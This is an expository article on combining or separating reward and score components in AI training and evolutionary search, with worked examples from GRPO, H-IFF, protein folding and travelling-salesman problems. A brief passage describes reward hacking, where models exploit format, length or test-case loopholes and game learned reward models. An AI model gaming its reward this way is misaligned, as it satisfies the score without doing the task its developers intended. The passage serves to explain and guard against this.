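# Training on a single score or selecting on its components

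## Scores, components and the argument for splitting them

Training an AI system, or searching for a better one, requires a score, which is a number used to rank versions of the system. Most systems have to be good in several ways, so developers measure several properties and combine the results. Each separately measured property or test result is called a *component*. The number made from the components, usually their weighted sum, is called the *total*. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts and receives a number for each, called the *reward*.

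A total is convenient because it ranks any two versions, but it loses information, since two versions with the same total may differ on every component. Some researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves programs and designs by repeated variation and selection, instead split one score into several, or add further scores to it, and use them separately in the search. They call this multi-objectivisation. People who train language models now raise related complaints about adding rewards together.

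These complaints are easy to confuse, but they are distinct, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others. A search may get stuck at a mediocre solution because every small change makes the total worse. A weighted sum may be unable to select certain compromises, whatever the weights. Adding the components may erase differences between attempts that training could have used. Or the components may measure the wrong thing, in which case how they are combined hardly matters.

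### A right answer, in the right format, and short

Suppose a developer is training a language model on mathematics problems and wants three things from each response. The answer should be right, the reasoning and the answer should sit between the proper tags, and the whole should be short. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives simple formulas for all three, each running from 0 to 1. Correctness is 1 if the answer that a program extracts from the response equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the response matches a fixed pattern. The length reward (call it brevity, since a high value means a short response) is 1 up to a lower threshold and falls to 0 at an upper one. The total is then

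total = *w*₁ × correctness + *w*₂ × format + *w*₃ × brevity

and the developer picks the three weights.

The components here are properties of a response, but they can also be individual tests. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes running the model's code against prepared test cases. Components can also come from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader (often another language model) checks one by one. *ConRub-Med* (2026) scores a response to a medical question +1 for each criterion it gets right, 0 for each it omits and −1 for each it gets wrong, then averages these scores.

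A component may itself combine several results. In the reward table of *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a program earns its correctness point only if it passes all the test cases, so a program that fails one test gets the same correctness score as one that fails every test. How far to split a score is therefore also a choice, and "correctness" can often be split further.

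### Keeping candidates and shifting probabilities

A score can act on a system in two different ways. One is selection. A *candidate* is anything a search can keep or discard, such as a model, a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a program or a prompt. *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?* (Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues, 2007) analyses one of the simplest selection procedures. It repeatedly makes a randomly altered copy of its current candidate and replaces the original if the copy scores at least as well. The procedure uses the score only to choose between the two, and it keeps the chosen candidate unchanged, including any faults.

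Gradient training adjusts a single model rather than discarding candidates. The model gives a probability to every possible response, and each training step changes its parameters slightly to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Recent work on language models often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model produces several attempts, or *rollouts*; Guo and colleagues used 16. A program computes a total score for each rollout. The rollout's *advantage* is the difference between its total and the group's average, scaled by how widely the group's totals vary. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of those with a negative one, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out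 that every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome.

A hypothetical group of four responses illustrates this effect in the running example. A correct answer earns 1 point, the correct format earns 0.5, and a short response earns 0.5.

| Rollout | Right answer | Right format | Short | Total | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
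| P | yes | yes | no | 1.5 | +0.625 |
| Q | no | yes | yes | 1.0 | +0.125 |
| R | yes | no | no | 1.0 | +0.125 |
| S | no | no | no | 0 | −0.875 |

Scaling changes the size of the values in the last column but not their signs. Rollout Q is wrong, but the update reinforces it with the same advantage as R, which is right. The update is working correctly. Q earned the points the developer assigned for neatness and brevity, and the group happened to score low enough for those points to put Q above the average.

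Comparing rollouts within a group also means that a component on which they all score the same cancels out. *Mental-R1* (2026) notes this for its own reward, which sums a format reward and an answer reward. Once the model always gets the format right, the format reward stops affecting which rollouts the update favours, however large its weight.

Keeping the components separate means different things in selection and in gradient training. A selection procedure can keep two candidates that are good at different things and choose between them later. Ordinary gradient training has one set of parameters, and each step has to move them in one direction. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, scales each reward separately within the group but still adds the results before the update.

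### Better, worse and incomparable

Comparing candidates without adding up their scores requires some vocabulary, which Brockhoff and colleagues illustrate with three candidates and three sets of scores. Their numbers can also describe three trained models if the columns stand for the scores in the running case, with 3 the best mark and 1 the worst.

| Model | Correctness | Format | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
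| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If we first compare only correctness and format, B beats A on both. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one, so B dominates A. C beats B on correctness but loses to it on format. Two candidates are *incomparable* if each beats the other on at least one component, so C is incomparable with B, and also with A. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Here it consists of B and C.

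A is better than B at brevity, so once brevity is added as a component, B no longer dominates A and all three models are on the front. In general, adding a component can make a ranked pair incomparable or break an exact tie, but it never makes an incomparable pair comparable.

The total always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, models A, B and C get 6, 7 and 5, so B wins. If correctness counts five times as much as each of the other components, they get 10, 15 and 17, so C wins. Dominance doesn't always rank two candidates, but when one dominates the other, it has the higher total under any positive weights.

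A selection procedure can use dominance alone. The one that Brockhoff and colleagues study keeps a collection of candidates. It rejects a new candidate only if some member dominates it, and drops any member that the new candidate dominates or exactly matches. Given all three columns, it would keep A, B and C. Given only the total, a procedure that keeps one candidate could pick any of the three, depending on the weights. Even A would win if brevity counted five times as much as each of the others.

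### Adding rewards is the normal practice

Developers of language models who have several rewards mostly add them together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as applying GRPO to the sum, and says it is common practice to express priorities through weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted sum the "dominant practical workaround". Both teams are proposing alternatives, so they have some reason to overstate how common this is, but the survey by Shen and colleagues gives the same picture, listing QwQ, Kimi k1.5 and GLM-4.5V among the models whose developers built a composite reward from several sources.

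Published recipes support this. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they also added a reward for staying in one language because people found the result more readable, although their tests showed that it slightly lowered performance. *OmniSapiens* (2026) weights the task reward at 0.8 and format at 0.2, and adds a length penalty scaled by 0.75. One baseline in *STAGE* (2026) averages fifteen rubric scores into one reward. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that transcribes pages, goes up to thirty-four components in sixteen panels.

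The weights in a single score set how much of one component can make up for a lack of another, and some of these trade-offs look odd. In the mathematics rewards of *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, a correct answer is worth 2.0 points. Tags, structure, the presence of a number and similar features are worth 1.7 together, so a well-formatted wrong answer can earn nearly half of the maximum. *ConRub-Med* deducts up to a full point for length, which is enough to cancel a perfect rubric score.

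*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, reports that its own weighted sum was flawed because the terms were independent, so the model earned points for grounding its answer whether or not the answer was correct. The sum produced better behaviour than correctness alone, but the paper says that it "describes a good agent without requiring one". One response is a *gated reward*, which gives credit for a less important component only once a more important one has reached a threshold. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* describes a similar device, a factor that cuts the credit for content when a transcription is far too long or too short. So practice is not purely additive, even where the reward is still mainly a sum.

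Changing the weights may not have the effect developers intend. In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) tested a setup almost identical to the running case, using an open model with 7 billion parameters and rewards for correctness, length and format. (Their length reward peaks at a target length instead of favouring the shortest response.) With a weight of 0.3 on correctness and 0.6 on length, the model solved 85.37% of a set of grade-school problems in 92.3 tokens on average. With those two weights swapped, it solved 87.34% in 93.5 tokens. *Train Long, Think Short* presents this as a controllable trade-off. Accuracy did move in the expected direction, but length changed by only about one token when its weight was halved. Liu and colleagues are more sceptical, having found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, training often favours the easier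 one regardless of the weights.

### Four premises

None of this yet shows that splitting the total would help. The argument that it would help a stuck search needs four things to be true:

1. The search can stop at a candidate where every small change lowers the total, though a better candidate exists further away. Such a candidate is a *local optimum*.
2. At that point the components show progress that the total hides.
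3. A method that keeps this progress can turn it into a better whole.
4. The components measure what the developer wants.

For the first premise, suppose the model in the running case has learned to answer in about eighty tokens, getting the easy problems right and the hard ones wrong. Slightly longer reasoning would lower its brevity score on every problem without solving any more of them. Much longer reasoning would solve many of the hard ones and raise the total score, but the model would first have to pass through intermediate lengths where the total is lower than it is now.

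A result from Hammoud and colleagues is consistent with this account. They trained one model with a fixed target of 87 tokens and another with a target that started at 256 and shrank to 87. The two models' final responses were about equally long, but the first model solved 82.71% of the grade-school problems and the second solved 86.20%. (The untrained model solved 83.55%, using far more tokens.) So a better solution was available, and training on the fixed target did not find it. This suggests that the first model sat at a local optimum but doesn't prove it, since the model may have explored too little. They also kept adding the components into a single score, which they changed over time, rather than splitting it.

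A search can also stall without being at a local optimum. If every rollout in a group receives the same total, all the advantages are zero and, as Shen and colleagues explain, the group contributes no learning signal. The search is then on a plateau, where small changes don't affect the total.

The second premise depends on how finely the score is split and on whether any component rises at the point where the search is stuck. In the eighty-token example, splitting the total into correctness, format and brevity would not help, because slightly longer reasoning improves none of the three. Suppose instead that the longer reasoning solves two hard problems but lowers the brevity score on every problem. The total may still fall, but correctness rises, so a search that scored correctness separately would have a reason to keep the variant. If the longer reasoning also led to failures on a few easy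 problems, only a score for each problem would reveal the gains on the hard ones.

Even then, the extra information can hurt the search. Brockhoff and colleagues observe that when a new component makes two candidates incomparable, it removes a direction that the search was following. This helps if the direction led to a dead end and hurts if it led to the best solutions. They proved that both happen on the same artificial problem, where adding one component made the search faster and adding a different one made it exponentially slower.

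The third premise concerns using promising candidates, which takes more than keeping them. A collection may hold one model that solves hard problems at great length and another that solves easy ones briefly, but no model that does both, so a further step has to build on the pair. Lexicase selection, which filters candidates on one test after another in random order, gives specialists a chance to become parents and relies on later variation to build on their strengths. Liang and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each reward and blend the policies during text generation. Experiments have to settle whether the blend is better than what training on a sum of the rewards would have produced, because the first two premises can't.

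The fourth premise concerns gaming, which can happen whether or not component scores are added. Shen and colleagues describe how a model can exploit loopholes in format, length or test cases to satisfy a rule without solving the task. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen models game them in long training runs. Splitting the score does not prevent this and can make it worse, because a search that keeps any candidate that leads on some component will also keep one that leads on a flawed component. For example, if the lower threshold in the length formula is zero, only an empty response earns full marks for brevity. A model that always returns nothing then has the highest brevity score, so no model that writes something can dominate it, and it stays on the Pareto front permanently.

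## Local optima of a single score, and what splitting it changes

Small artificial problems are good for checking whether a search gets stuck and whether splitting the score frees it, because we can list every candidate and see where the search stops. The standard example is the Hierarchical-if-and-only-if function (H-IFF), which Watson and Pollack use to compare search methods in *Hierarchically Consistent Test Problems for Genetic Algorithms*. Knowles, Watson and Corne split its score in two in 2001, and *Multi-objectivization Inspired Metaheuristics for the Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Shi, Sun and Zhang, 2019) credits them with coining the word multi-objectivisation.

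### A trap on eight bits

A candidate in H-IFF is a string of zeros and ones whose length is a power of two. Its score is the sum of points earned by the whole string, its halves, its quarters, and so on down to single bits. Each of these blocks earns points equal to its length if all its bits are the same and nothing otherwise, so a single bit always earns one point. With 8 bits, the string 11111111 earns 8 points at each of four levels (single bits, pairs, fours and the whole string), for a total of 32. This is the highest possible score, and 00000000 also earns it.

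The string 00001111 earns 8 points for its single bits, 8 for its pairs and 8 for its two fours, but nothing for the whole, so its total is 24. Flipping any one bit breaks a pair and a four, lowering the total to 18. Only four of the 256 strings score 24 or more: the two optima, this string and its mirror image 11110000. Both optima are four flips away and the mirror image is eight, so changing one, two or three bits always lowers the total. A search that keeps one candidate and never accepts a lower total can't improve on 00001111 until it flips all four bits in one half at once.

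Such traps are common in H-IFF. Watson and Pollack point out that every string built from the pairs 00 and 11 is a local optimum for one-bit changes. There are 16 of these strings on 8 bits (counting the two global optima) and more than four billion on 64 bits. Even with a population of 1,000, their ordinary genetic algorithm, which recombined candidates, succeeded reliably only on 16 bits, the smallest size in that experiment. It did better with a mechanism that kept the population diverse.

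*A New Algorithm for Adaptive Online Selection of Auxiliary Objectives* (Buzdalova and Buzdalov, 2014) gives formulas for splitting the total into a score for ones and a score for zeros. Blocks of ones count towards the first score and blocks of zeros towards the second, so the two add up to the original total. The table shows each flip on a route from the trap to an optimum.

| String | Score for ones | Score for zeros | Total |
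|---|---|---|---|
| 00001111 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 00011111 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| 00111111 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 01111111 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| 11111111 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The total drops at the first step and stays below 24 until the last one. The score for ones rises at every step while the score for zeros falls, so none of these strings dominates another. A search that rejects a change only when the current candidate dominates the new one can therefore walk the whole route. No other 8-bit string dominates any of the five either, so they all lie on the Pareto front. (No weighting of the two scores would ever put the first four strings on top, but that is a problem about trade-offs rather than traps.)

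This example is unusually favorable to splitting, because whoever chose the split already knew what the solutions looked like. Turning a zero into a one always raises the score for ones, so a plain hill-climber using that score alone would go from any string straight to 11111111.

Besides removing the traps, the split makes every string incomparable with all its neighbours, because any one-bit flip raises one of the two scores and lowers the other. A search that holds a single candidate and accepts incomparable changes will therefore accept every flip it tries, so it follows a random walk and does not stay at the optimum when it reaches it.

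Buzdalova and Buzdalov tested something close to this with a hill-climber that flipped one random bit at a time for 500,000 evaluations, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. One version repeatedly chose at random which score to follow. On 16 bits, it reached the optimum of 80 in every run, while the hill-climber that used only the total averaged 41.6. On 32 bits, where the optimum is 192, random switching averaged 62.0 and the total alone averaged 83.4. Random switching also did worse at every larger size, up to 2,048 bits. It probably succeeded on 16 bits because there are only 65,536 strings of that length, so a wandering search can easily find an optimum by chance in 500,000 evaluations, whereas there are over four billion strings of 32 bits.

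They also tried a method that learns during the run which score to follow and sticks with it for longer. It averaged 108.9 on 32 bits. On 2,048 bits it averaged 6,147.6, compared with 5,401.7 for the total, but the difference was not statistically significant and the method's results varied enormously between runs. The optimum there scores 24,576, so the average and the spread are about what we would expect if four runs in a hundred found it and the rest did no better than with the total. Every run included a component that led straight to the optimum, but the method seldom settled on it.

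### Splitting can only remove comparisons

The loss of guidance on H-IFF is an extreme case of a general result. In *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions*, Handl, Lovell and Knowles (2008) found that splitting a score can change the search landscape only by creating plateaus of incomparable candidates.

Splitting the score into components never reverses a ranking, because a candidate that dominates another also has the higher total. It can't break a tie either, because two candidates with equal totals either match on every component or have gains on some that offset losses on others, so neither dominates. It can only leave unranked a pair that the total ranked.

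Splitting the score therefore removes traps and never adds any, at least for a search that holds one candidate and moves to any neighbour that the candidate doesn't dominate. Such a search is stuck only if its candidate dominates every neighbour. The candidate then also has a higher total than every neighbour, so a search on the total would be stuck there too. A search on the total can also get stuck where the split search doesn't, as at 00001111.

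The cost follows from the same argument. Useful rankings disappear along with misleading ones, and nothing in the act of splitting favours removing the misleading ones. (More components generally mean more incomparable pairs, and so less guidance.)

Some papers appear to contradict this, but only because they define "local optimum" differently. A *Pareto local optimum* is a candidate that no neighbour dominates. By that definition, splitting tends to produce more local optima, and on H-IFF every string is one. Search on the split score escapes the single score's local optima entirely by accepting changes that are neither better nor worse, so a search that accepted only dominating neighbours would stop at the first string it tried.

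Most practical methods also keep an *archive* of the candidates found so far that no other known candidate dominates. Handl, Lovell and Knowles, in *Investigations into the Effect of Multiobjectivization in Protein Structure Prediction*, remark that methods without one are rarely practicable in real problems. Comparing each new candidate with everything in the archive restores some direction to the search. On 8-bit H-IFF, a search without an archive would accept a move from 00011111, which scores (13, 5), to 01011111, which scores (14, 2), even though the move breaks up a pair of zeros for little gain. If the archive already holds 00111111, which scores (16, 4), the search rejects the move because 00111111 beats the new candidate on both scores. The archive also keeps any optimum the search finds, even if the search then moves on.

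But with an archive, the guarantee about traps no longer holds. Suppose the current candidate scores (5, 1), a neighbour scores (4, 3), and the archive holds a candidate from elsewhere that scores (4, 4). A search on the total would accept the neighbour, since 7 beats 6, but the search with the archive rejects it because the stored candidate dominates it. If that neighbour was the only way forward, the archive has created a trap. *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions* says that an archive may partly reverse the reduction in local optima. Its analysis of four example functions found that splitting can help or hurt, and so can the archive. In each case the difference was between a running time that grows polynomially with problem size and one that grows exponentially.

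### Adding a score that was not in the total

The other form of multi-objectivisation adds a new score alongside the old one. Unlike a split, an added score can break ties, so it can help or hurt the search more than a split can. Brockhoff and colleagues proved that, on one problem, an added score can cause a speed-up or an exponential slowdown, and both proofs depend on such ties.

Their problem uses strings of *n* bits, and the goal is the string of all ones. Most strings score one point for each zero, which leads the search away from the goal. The exceptions are strings that consist of a run of ones followed by zeros, such as 11100000. They all score *n* + 1, more than any ordinary string, and the goal scores *n* + 2. So the search typically finds one of these special strings well short of the goal and then has to lengthen the run of ones with no guidance, since every length scores the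 same. It drifts back and forth until it arrives. (This is a plateau rather than a local optimum.)

| Scores used | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|
| The original score alone | on the order of *n*³ |
| Original score and number of ones | at most on the order of *n*² log *n* |
| Original score and number of zeros | exponential in *n*, with high probability |
| Original score and its mirror image | at most on the order of *n*² log *n* |

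If we ignore constant factors, *n*³ is a million steps for 100 bits and *n*² log *n* is about 46,000. Counting ones helps because it breaks the ties along the plateau in the direction that leads toward the goal. If we count zeros instead, the search moves toward ever shorter runs of ones and can then reach the goal only by flipping at least a third of all the bits in a single step.

The two added scores are equally simple, and each is easy to optimise by itself. Only the location of the goal distinguishes them, and a search is supposed to find that location.

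More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that using the original score and its mirror image together is faster than using either alone. The mirrored score swaps the roles of zeros and ones, so it has its own plateau and goal at the opposite end and takes just as long to optimise alone. Away from that plateau it counts ones, which provides the guidance that the original score lacks. Two components can therefore guide a search together even if each alone leaves it without direction, provided that their plateaus lie in different places.

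These functions are artificial, but Brockhoff and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that simple evolutionary searches solve some ordinary problems faster with two objectives than with one. The proofs cover the shortest-path problem and the minimum spanning tree problem (connecting all points of a network with the smallest total edge weight).

An added score can also help when the original one is too coarse. Buzdalova and Buzdalov used a target that counts the ones in a string, divides by a number *k* and drops the remainder, so the score changes only after several correct flips. For 40 bits and *k* = 4, their hill-climber needed 93,228 generations on average with the target alone. Switching at random between the target and the plain count of ones reduced this to 19,659, and their learning method needed 415. A reward given only when a program passes every test is coarse in the same way,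 and the number of tests passed would be the finer score. The gain here depends on improvements in the finer score leading toward improvements in the coarse one.

In all these cases, the useful added score contains information about where the goal is. Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes*, asked what happens when the added score contains none. NK-landscapes are random test problems in which each of *N* bits contributes to the score in a way that depends on *K* other bits, so a higher *K* makes the problem more rugged. Their local optima tend to form clusters called *funnels*. A search can move between optima within a funnel but seldom leaves it, and the best solution may be in another funnel.

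For each target problem, Tanaka and colleagues generated a random helper score with *K* = 0, which had a single easily found peak and no relation to the target. They then checked whether one-bit steps through the combined problem's Pareto local optima connected the helper's peak to the target's best solution. Such a path existed in more than 85% of cases for every setting except the easiest pairing (*K* = 0 with *K* = 2), so an arbitrary second score usually connected the funnels.

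They also tested a search that uses the bridge. It starts at the helper's peak and repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the best target score, as long as the current candidate doesn't dominate that neighbour and the search hasn't visited it before. They compared it with iterated local search, which climbs to a local optimum, flips a few random bits and climbs again. The new search found the best solution more often for every *K* from 4 to 10, but less often for *K* = 2, where a single funnel covers nearly everything. On the most rugged problems it succeeded only about 30% of the time. The connected region was large and sparse, and the search ran into dead ends.

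This evidence comes from experiments on very small problems. The strings had 18 bits, so the 32,400 evaluations allowed could cover about an eighth of all possible strings. Tanaka and colleagues also did not test a search that avoids revisiting strings but has no helper, so some of the improvement may come from the ban on revisiting.

### Proteins and travelling salesmen

A protein molecule folds into a shape with low energy, and a standard way to predict the shape is to search for the lowest value of an energy function. This function is a sum of components. The one that Handl and colleagues used has six terms. Four concern the chemical bonds (their lengths, angles and twists), and two concern forces between atoms that no bond connects. The non-bonded terms vary by several orders of magnitude more than the others and usually swamp them. Handl and colleagues split the total into these two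 groups and compared three hill-climbers:

- one that used only the total;
- one that used the two components and an archive;
- a hybrid that used the total until 20 moves in a row had failed, then used the components until it found a new lowest energy.

All three methods changed the molecule's angles by random amounts and ran for 10,000 steps. The first test molecule, alanine dipeptide, has only two adjustable angles. When the typical change was 35 degrees or more, all three methods reliably found the lowest energy, −16.98. With smaller changes, the total-only search got stuck most often. The hybrid and total-only searches usually followed the same path until they reached a local optimum, which only the hybrid then left.

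On a larger molecule, Metenkephalin, with 17 angles, the better search depended on the step size. When the typical change was below 15 degrees, the search on the total beat the search on components (p = 0.00014), which spent too long moving across plateaus of incomparable shapes. At 15 degrees and above, the search on components did better (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). The hybrid was among the better methods in both ranges. This fits the theory well, because the hybrid follows the total while it is making progress and abandons it only when it is stuck.

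To test whether the bonded component gave the search useful information or only let it drift, Handl and colleagues replaced the real split with arbitrary ones. They used some other quantity *r* as one component and the total energy minus *r* as the other, so the two still added up to the total energy. On the small molecule, the best choice of *r* was the sum of the angles, which changes smoothly but carries no information about energy. How informative *r* was made very little difference. On the larger molecule, with changes of 15 degrees or more, the real split beat the smooth arbitrary one (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). So part of the benefit comes from drift, which almost any smooth second score would provide, and on the larger, harder molecule part of it seems to come from what the components measure.

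Handl and colleagues also gave the hill-climbers another way to escape local optima, a large jump that mixes the current shape with a random one. Each search made this jump with a probability of 0.7 at every step. The total-only search improved greatly at small step sizes, while the searches that used components got worse. With each method at its best settings, they found no statistically significant difference in the energy reached. With only 15 runs per setting on this molecule, they could have missed a modest difference, but the results give no evidence that using components is better than large jumps for escaping local optima. The search on components was slightly less sensitive to step size, and it produced a set of alternative shapes without extra computation.

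Shi and colleagues used components in a more limited role, on the travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. They split the length of every road at random into two parts, so every tour has two partial lengths that add up to its total length. Their method searches on total length until it reaches a local optimum. It then looks at the neighbouring tours (those that differ by two roads) and searches for a shorter tour around the ones that the current tour doesn't dominate. The components only determine where to search, and a new tour still counts as an improvement only if its total length is shorter, so this part of the method can't drift away from a good tour.

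They first checked whether the components help identify neighbours that lead to shorter tours, using 10,000 local optima for each of five problems. In a problem with 99 cities, only 0.61% of neighbouring tours had a neighbour that was shorter than the local optimum. When they split the score into two almost uncorrelated parts, the figure was 7.63% among neighbours that the local optimum did not dominate and 0.29% among those it did. The pattern was the same in the other problems.

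In the full test, Shi and colleagues ran each method 50 times per problem, with up to ten billion evaluations per run. The method with components found the best tour in every run on all five problems. Ordinary iterated local search did so on two problems, and a version that searched around all neighbours without using the components did so on three. The component method's results use the best of eight splits for each problem, which makes it look better, although most of the eight did better than the alternatives. Shi and colleagues do not claim that it competes with the best travelling-salesman methods.

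Part of this success may have a simpler explanation, which is that selecting on the components sometimes amounts to little more than picking the neighbours that lengthen the tour least. If the two costs of a tour are strongly correlated, a neighbour is non-dominated only when it is barely longer than the current tour. With the most correlated split in the 99-city problem, only about five of the 4,752 neighbours were selected, and 38% of those selected were promising. Shi and colleagues argue that a cut-off on tour length would be hard to set for problems of different scales. But they compared their method with searching all neighbours, so their results don't show how well a cut-off would have worked.

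### The same trap in gradient training

Gradient training has traps too, and two yes-or-no properties are enough to build one. Suppose a model writes programs that save data and load it again, and it can use an old or a new file format for each of the two jobs. Using the new format for both works best and pays 3. Using it for neither also works and pays 2. Using it for only one produces a program that can't read its own files, which pays 0. The model chooses the new format for saving with probability *p* and, independently, for loading with probability *q*. Its expected reward is

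3*pq* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

and the gradient with respect to *p* is 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 2. By symmetry, the gradient with respect to *q* is 5*p* − 2.

If both probabilities start at 0.3, both gradients are −0.5. Training lowers *p* and *q*, which makes the gradients more negative, and ends with the old format for both jobs and a reward of 2. If both start above 0.4, training ends with a reward of 3. The barrier between these outcomes is small. Raising both probabilities together from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the expected reward from 1.25 to 1.20, and raising them further increases it to 3.

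Training gets stuck on the old format even though the model already samples the better solution. At the start, 9% of its programs use the new format for both saving and loading, and a group of 16 rollouts has a 78% chance of containing at least one. These programs get the highest reward, and each one makes the new format more likely. But given how the model currently loads files, saving in the old format gets a higher reward on average. Loading matches the old format 70% of the time, for a reward of 2 and an average of 1.4. It matches the new format only 30% of the time, for a reward of 3 and an average of 0.9.

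The trap depends on the two choices being independent. If training could set the probability of each of the four combinations directly, moving probability to the best one would always raise the expected reward, so there would be no trap. A language model is somewhere in between, because it writes the loading code after the saving code and can learn to match them.

Splitting the payoff exactly doesn't help here. The natural split has one component paying 3 when both jobs use the new format and another paying 2 when neither does. Their gradients with respect to *p* are 3*q* and −2(1 − *q*), which again sum to 5*q* − 2. This holds for any plain sum, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A selection procedure that kept the components apart would also be stuck, because the program that uses only old formats scores (0, 2) and switching one job gives (0, 0), which (0, 2) dominates.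 Splitting helped on H-IFF because the score for ones gave credit for partial progress, which neither component does here.

Rewarding each property separately does work, with 1 point for saving in the new format and 1 for loading in it. Both gradients are then positive from any starting point, and training reaches the combination with a payoff of 3. These rewards add new information from a developer who believes that the new format is better, and they play the same role as the count of ones in the proof by Brockhoff and colleagues. They are not a split of the original payoff, and no split by property could reproduce it. If each property contributed a fixed amount, the payoffs for both and neither would have the same sum as the two payoffs for one alone, but the first sum is 5 and the second is 0.

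If the developer is wrong, the same rewards do harm. With the two values swapped, using the old format for both jobs gives a reward of 3, and using the new one gives 2. The gradient of the original reward becomes 5*q* − 3, and training from 0.3 goes to the best solution without help. The separate rewards still push both probabilities up, so training with them ends at the worse solution.

A developer can hedge by keeping the original reward and adding a smaller bonus for each property. With a bonus of *b*, the gradient at the start is *b* − 0.5 under the first set of payoffs and *b* − 1.5 under the swapped ones, so any bonus between 0.5 and 1.5 leads to the right solution in both cases. Under the first set, the developer can remove the bonus once both probabilities have passed 0.4. But this range depends on the starting point and on all the payoffs, including the payoff of the solution that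 training has not yet reached.

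## Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

A weighted sum can also miss a good candidate even when the search doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. Some candidates never have the highest total, whatever weights the developer picks, so even a perfect search will never return them.

Suppose three programs get scores out of 10 for how well they work and how well they resist attack. Program A scores (10, 0) because it does everything its users ask but has no defense against attackers. Program B scores (0, 10) because it rejects every request. Program C scores (4, 4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, and a developer may well want C because it is the only usable one.

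Let *w* be the weight on working and 1 − *w* the weight on security. A's total is 10*w*, B's is 10(1 − *w*), and C's is 4 whatever *w* is. One of the two weights is always at least ½, so either A or B scores at least 5, and C never has the highest total. Large jumps and restarts, which help a search escape a local optimum, make it more likely to end at A or B.

C wins under a different score, which is the larger of a program's shortfalls from a perfect 10 on each component, with the lowest score winning. A and B each score 10, and C scores 6.

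### The shape of the front

On a graph of the programs with working on one axis and security on the other, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the total moves this line outward until it touches only the last candidate. The straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below it, so any equal-total line through C has A or B beyond it. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie above the line from A to B and would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

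A front with a dent like this one is called *concave*, or non-convex. In general, some weighted sum ranks a candidate first (perhaps in a tie) exactly when no mixture of the other candidates, averaged component by component, beats it on every component. Here the half-and-half mixture of A and B averages (5, 5), which beats C.

The score based on shortfalls is called the Chebyshev score (or Tchebycheff, depending on the transliteration). In its weighted form it is

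score = the largest, over all components *j*, of *w*ⱼ × (*z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

where *f*ⱼ is the candidate's score on component *j*, *z*ⱼ is the best known score on that component, and the lowest result wins. The weights still express a preference. In the example, C wins if the weight on working is between 0.375 and 0.625, and outside that range A or B wins. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares three ways of scoring policies and settles on Chebyshev, because it lets a developer steer towards a chosen trade-off and can reach every policy on the front.

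Because this score counts only the worst component, (4, 4) ties with (4, 9), even though (4, 9) dominates it. Adding a tiny multiple of the ordinary total breaks such ties. The score is still a single number, though, and a search on it can get stuck like a search on any other.

Other single numbers also work here. Adding the square roots of the components gives about 3.2 for A and B and 4 for C, so C wins, which it does not when we add the raw components.

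### Averaging the two extremes

A serious objection to choosing C is that a developer who uses A half the time and B half the time averages (5, 5), which is better than C on both components.

The objection generalises. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a policy that behaves like one policy with probability λ and like another otherwise has an average return of λ times the first policy's return plus (1 − λ) times the second's. Mixing therefore fills in any dent. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), the achievable average returns form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents. The Pareto front lies on its boundary, and mixing the policies at the two ends of an edge gives the points along it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that mixing also suffices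 for non-linear preferences. If the developer scores the averages, and the score improves whenever any one component does, then a mixture of at most *K* deterministic policies is optimal, where *K* is the number of components.

If mixing is allowed and only averages matter, every point on the front has the top total under some weights, but training may not find that point, because others can tie with it. With equal weights, A, B and all their mixtures tie at 5, so training on the sum doesn't favor the balanced mixture. The slightest change in the weights gives A or B alone the top total.

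*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses linear programming to find the weights at which the worst component's average is as high as possible. In the example, the best achievable weighted total is the larger of 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*). Its minimum is 5, at *w* = ½, and 5 is also the highest value any mixture can reach on its worse component.

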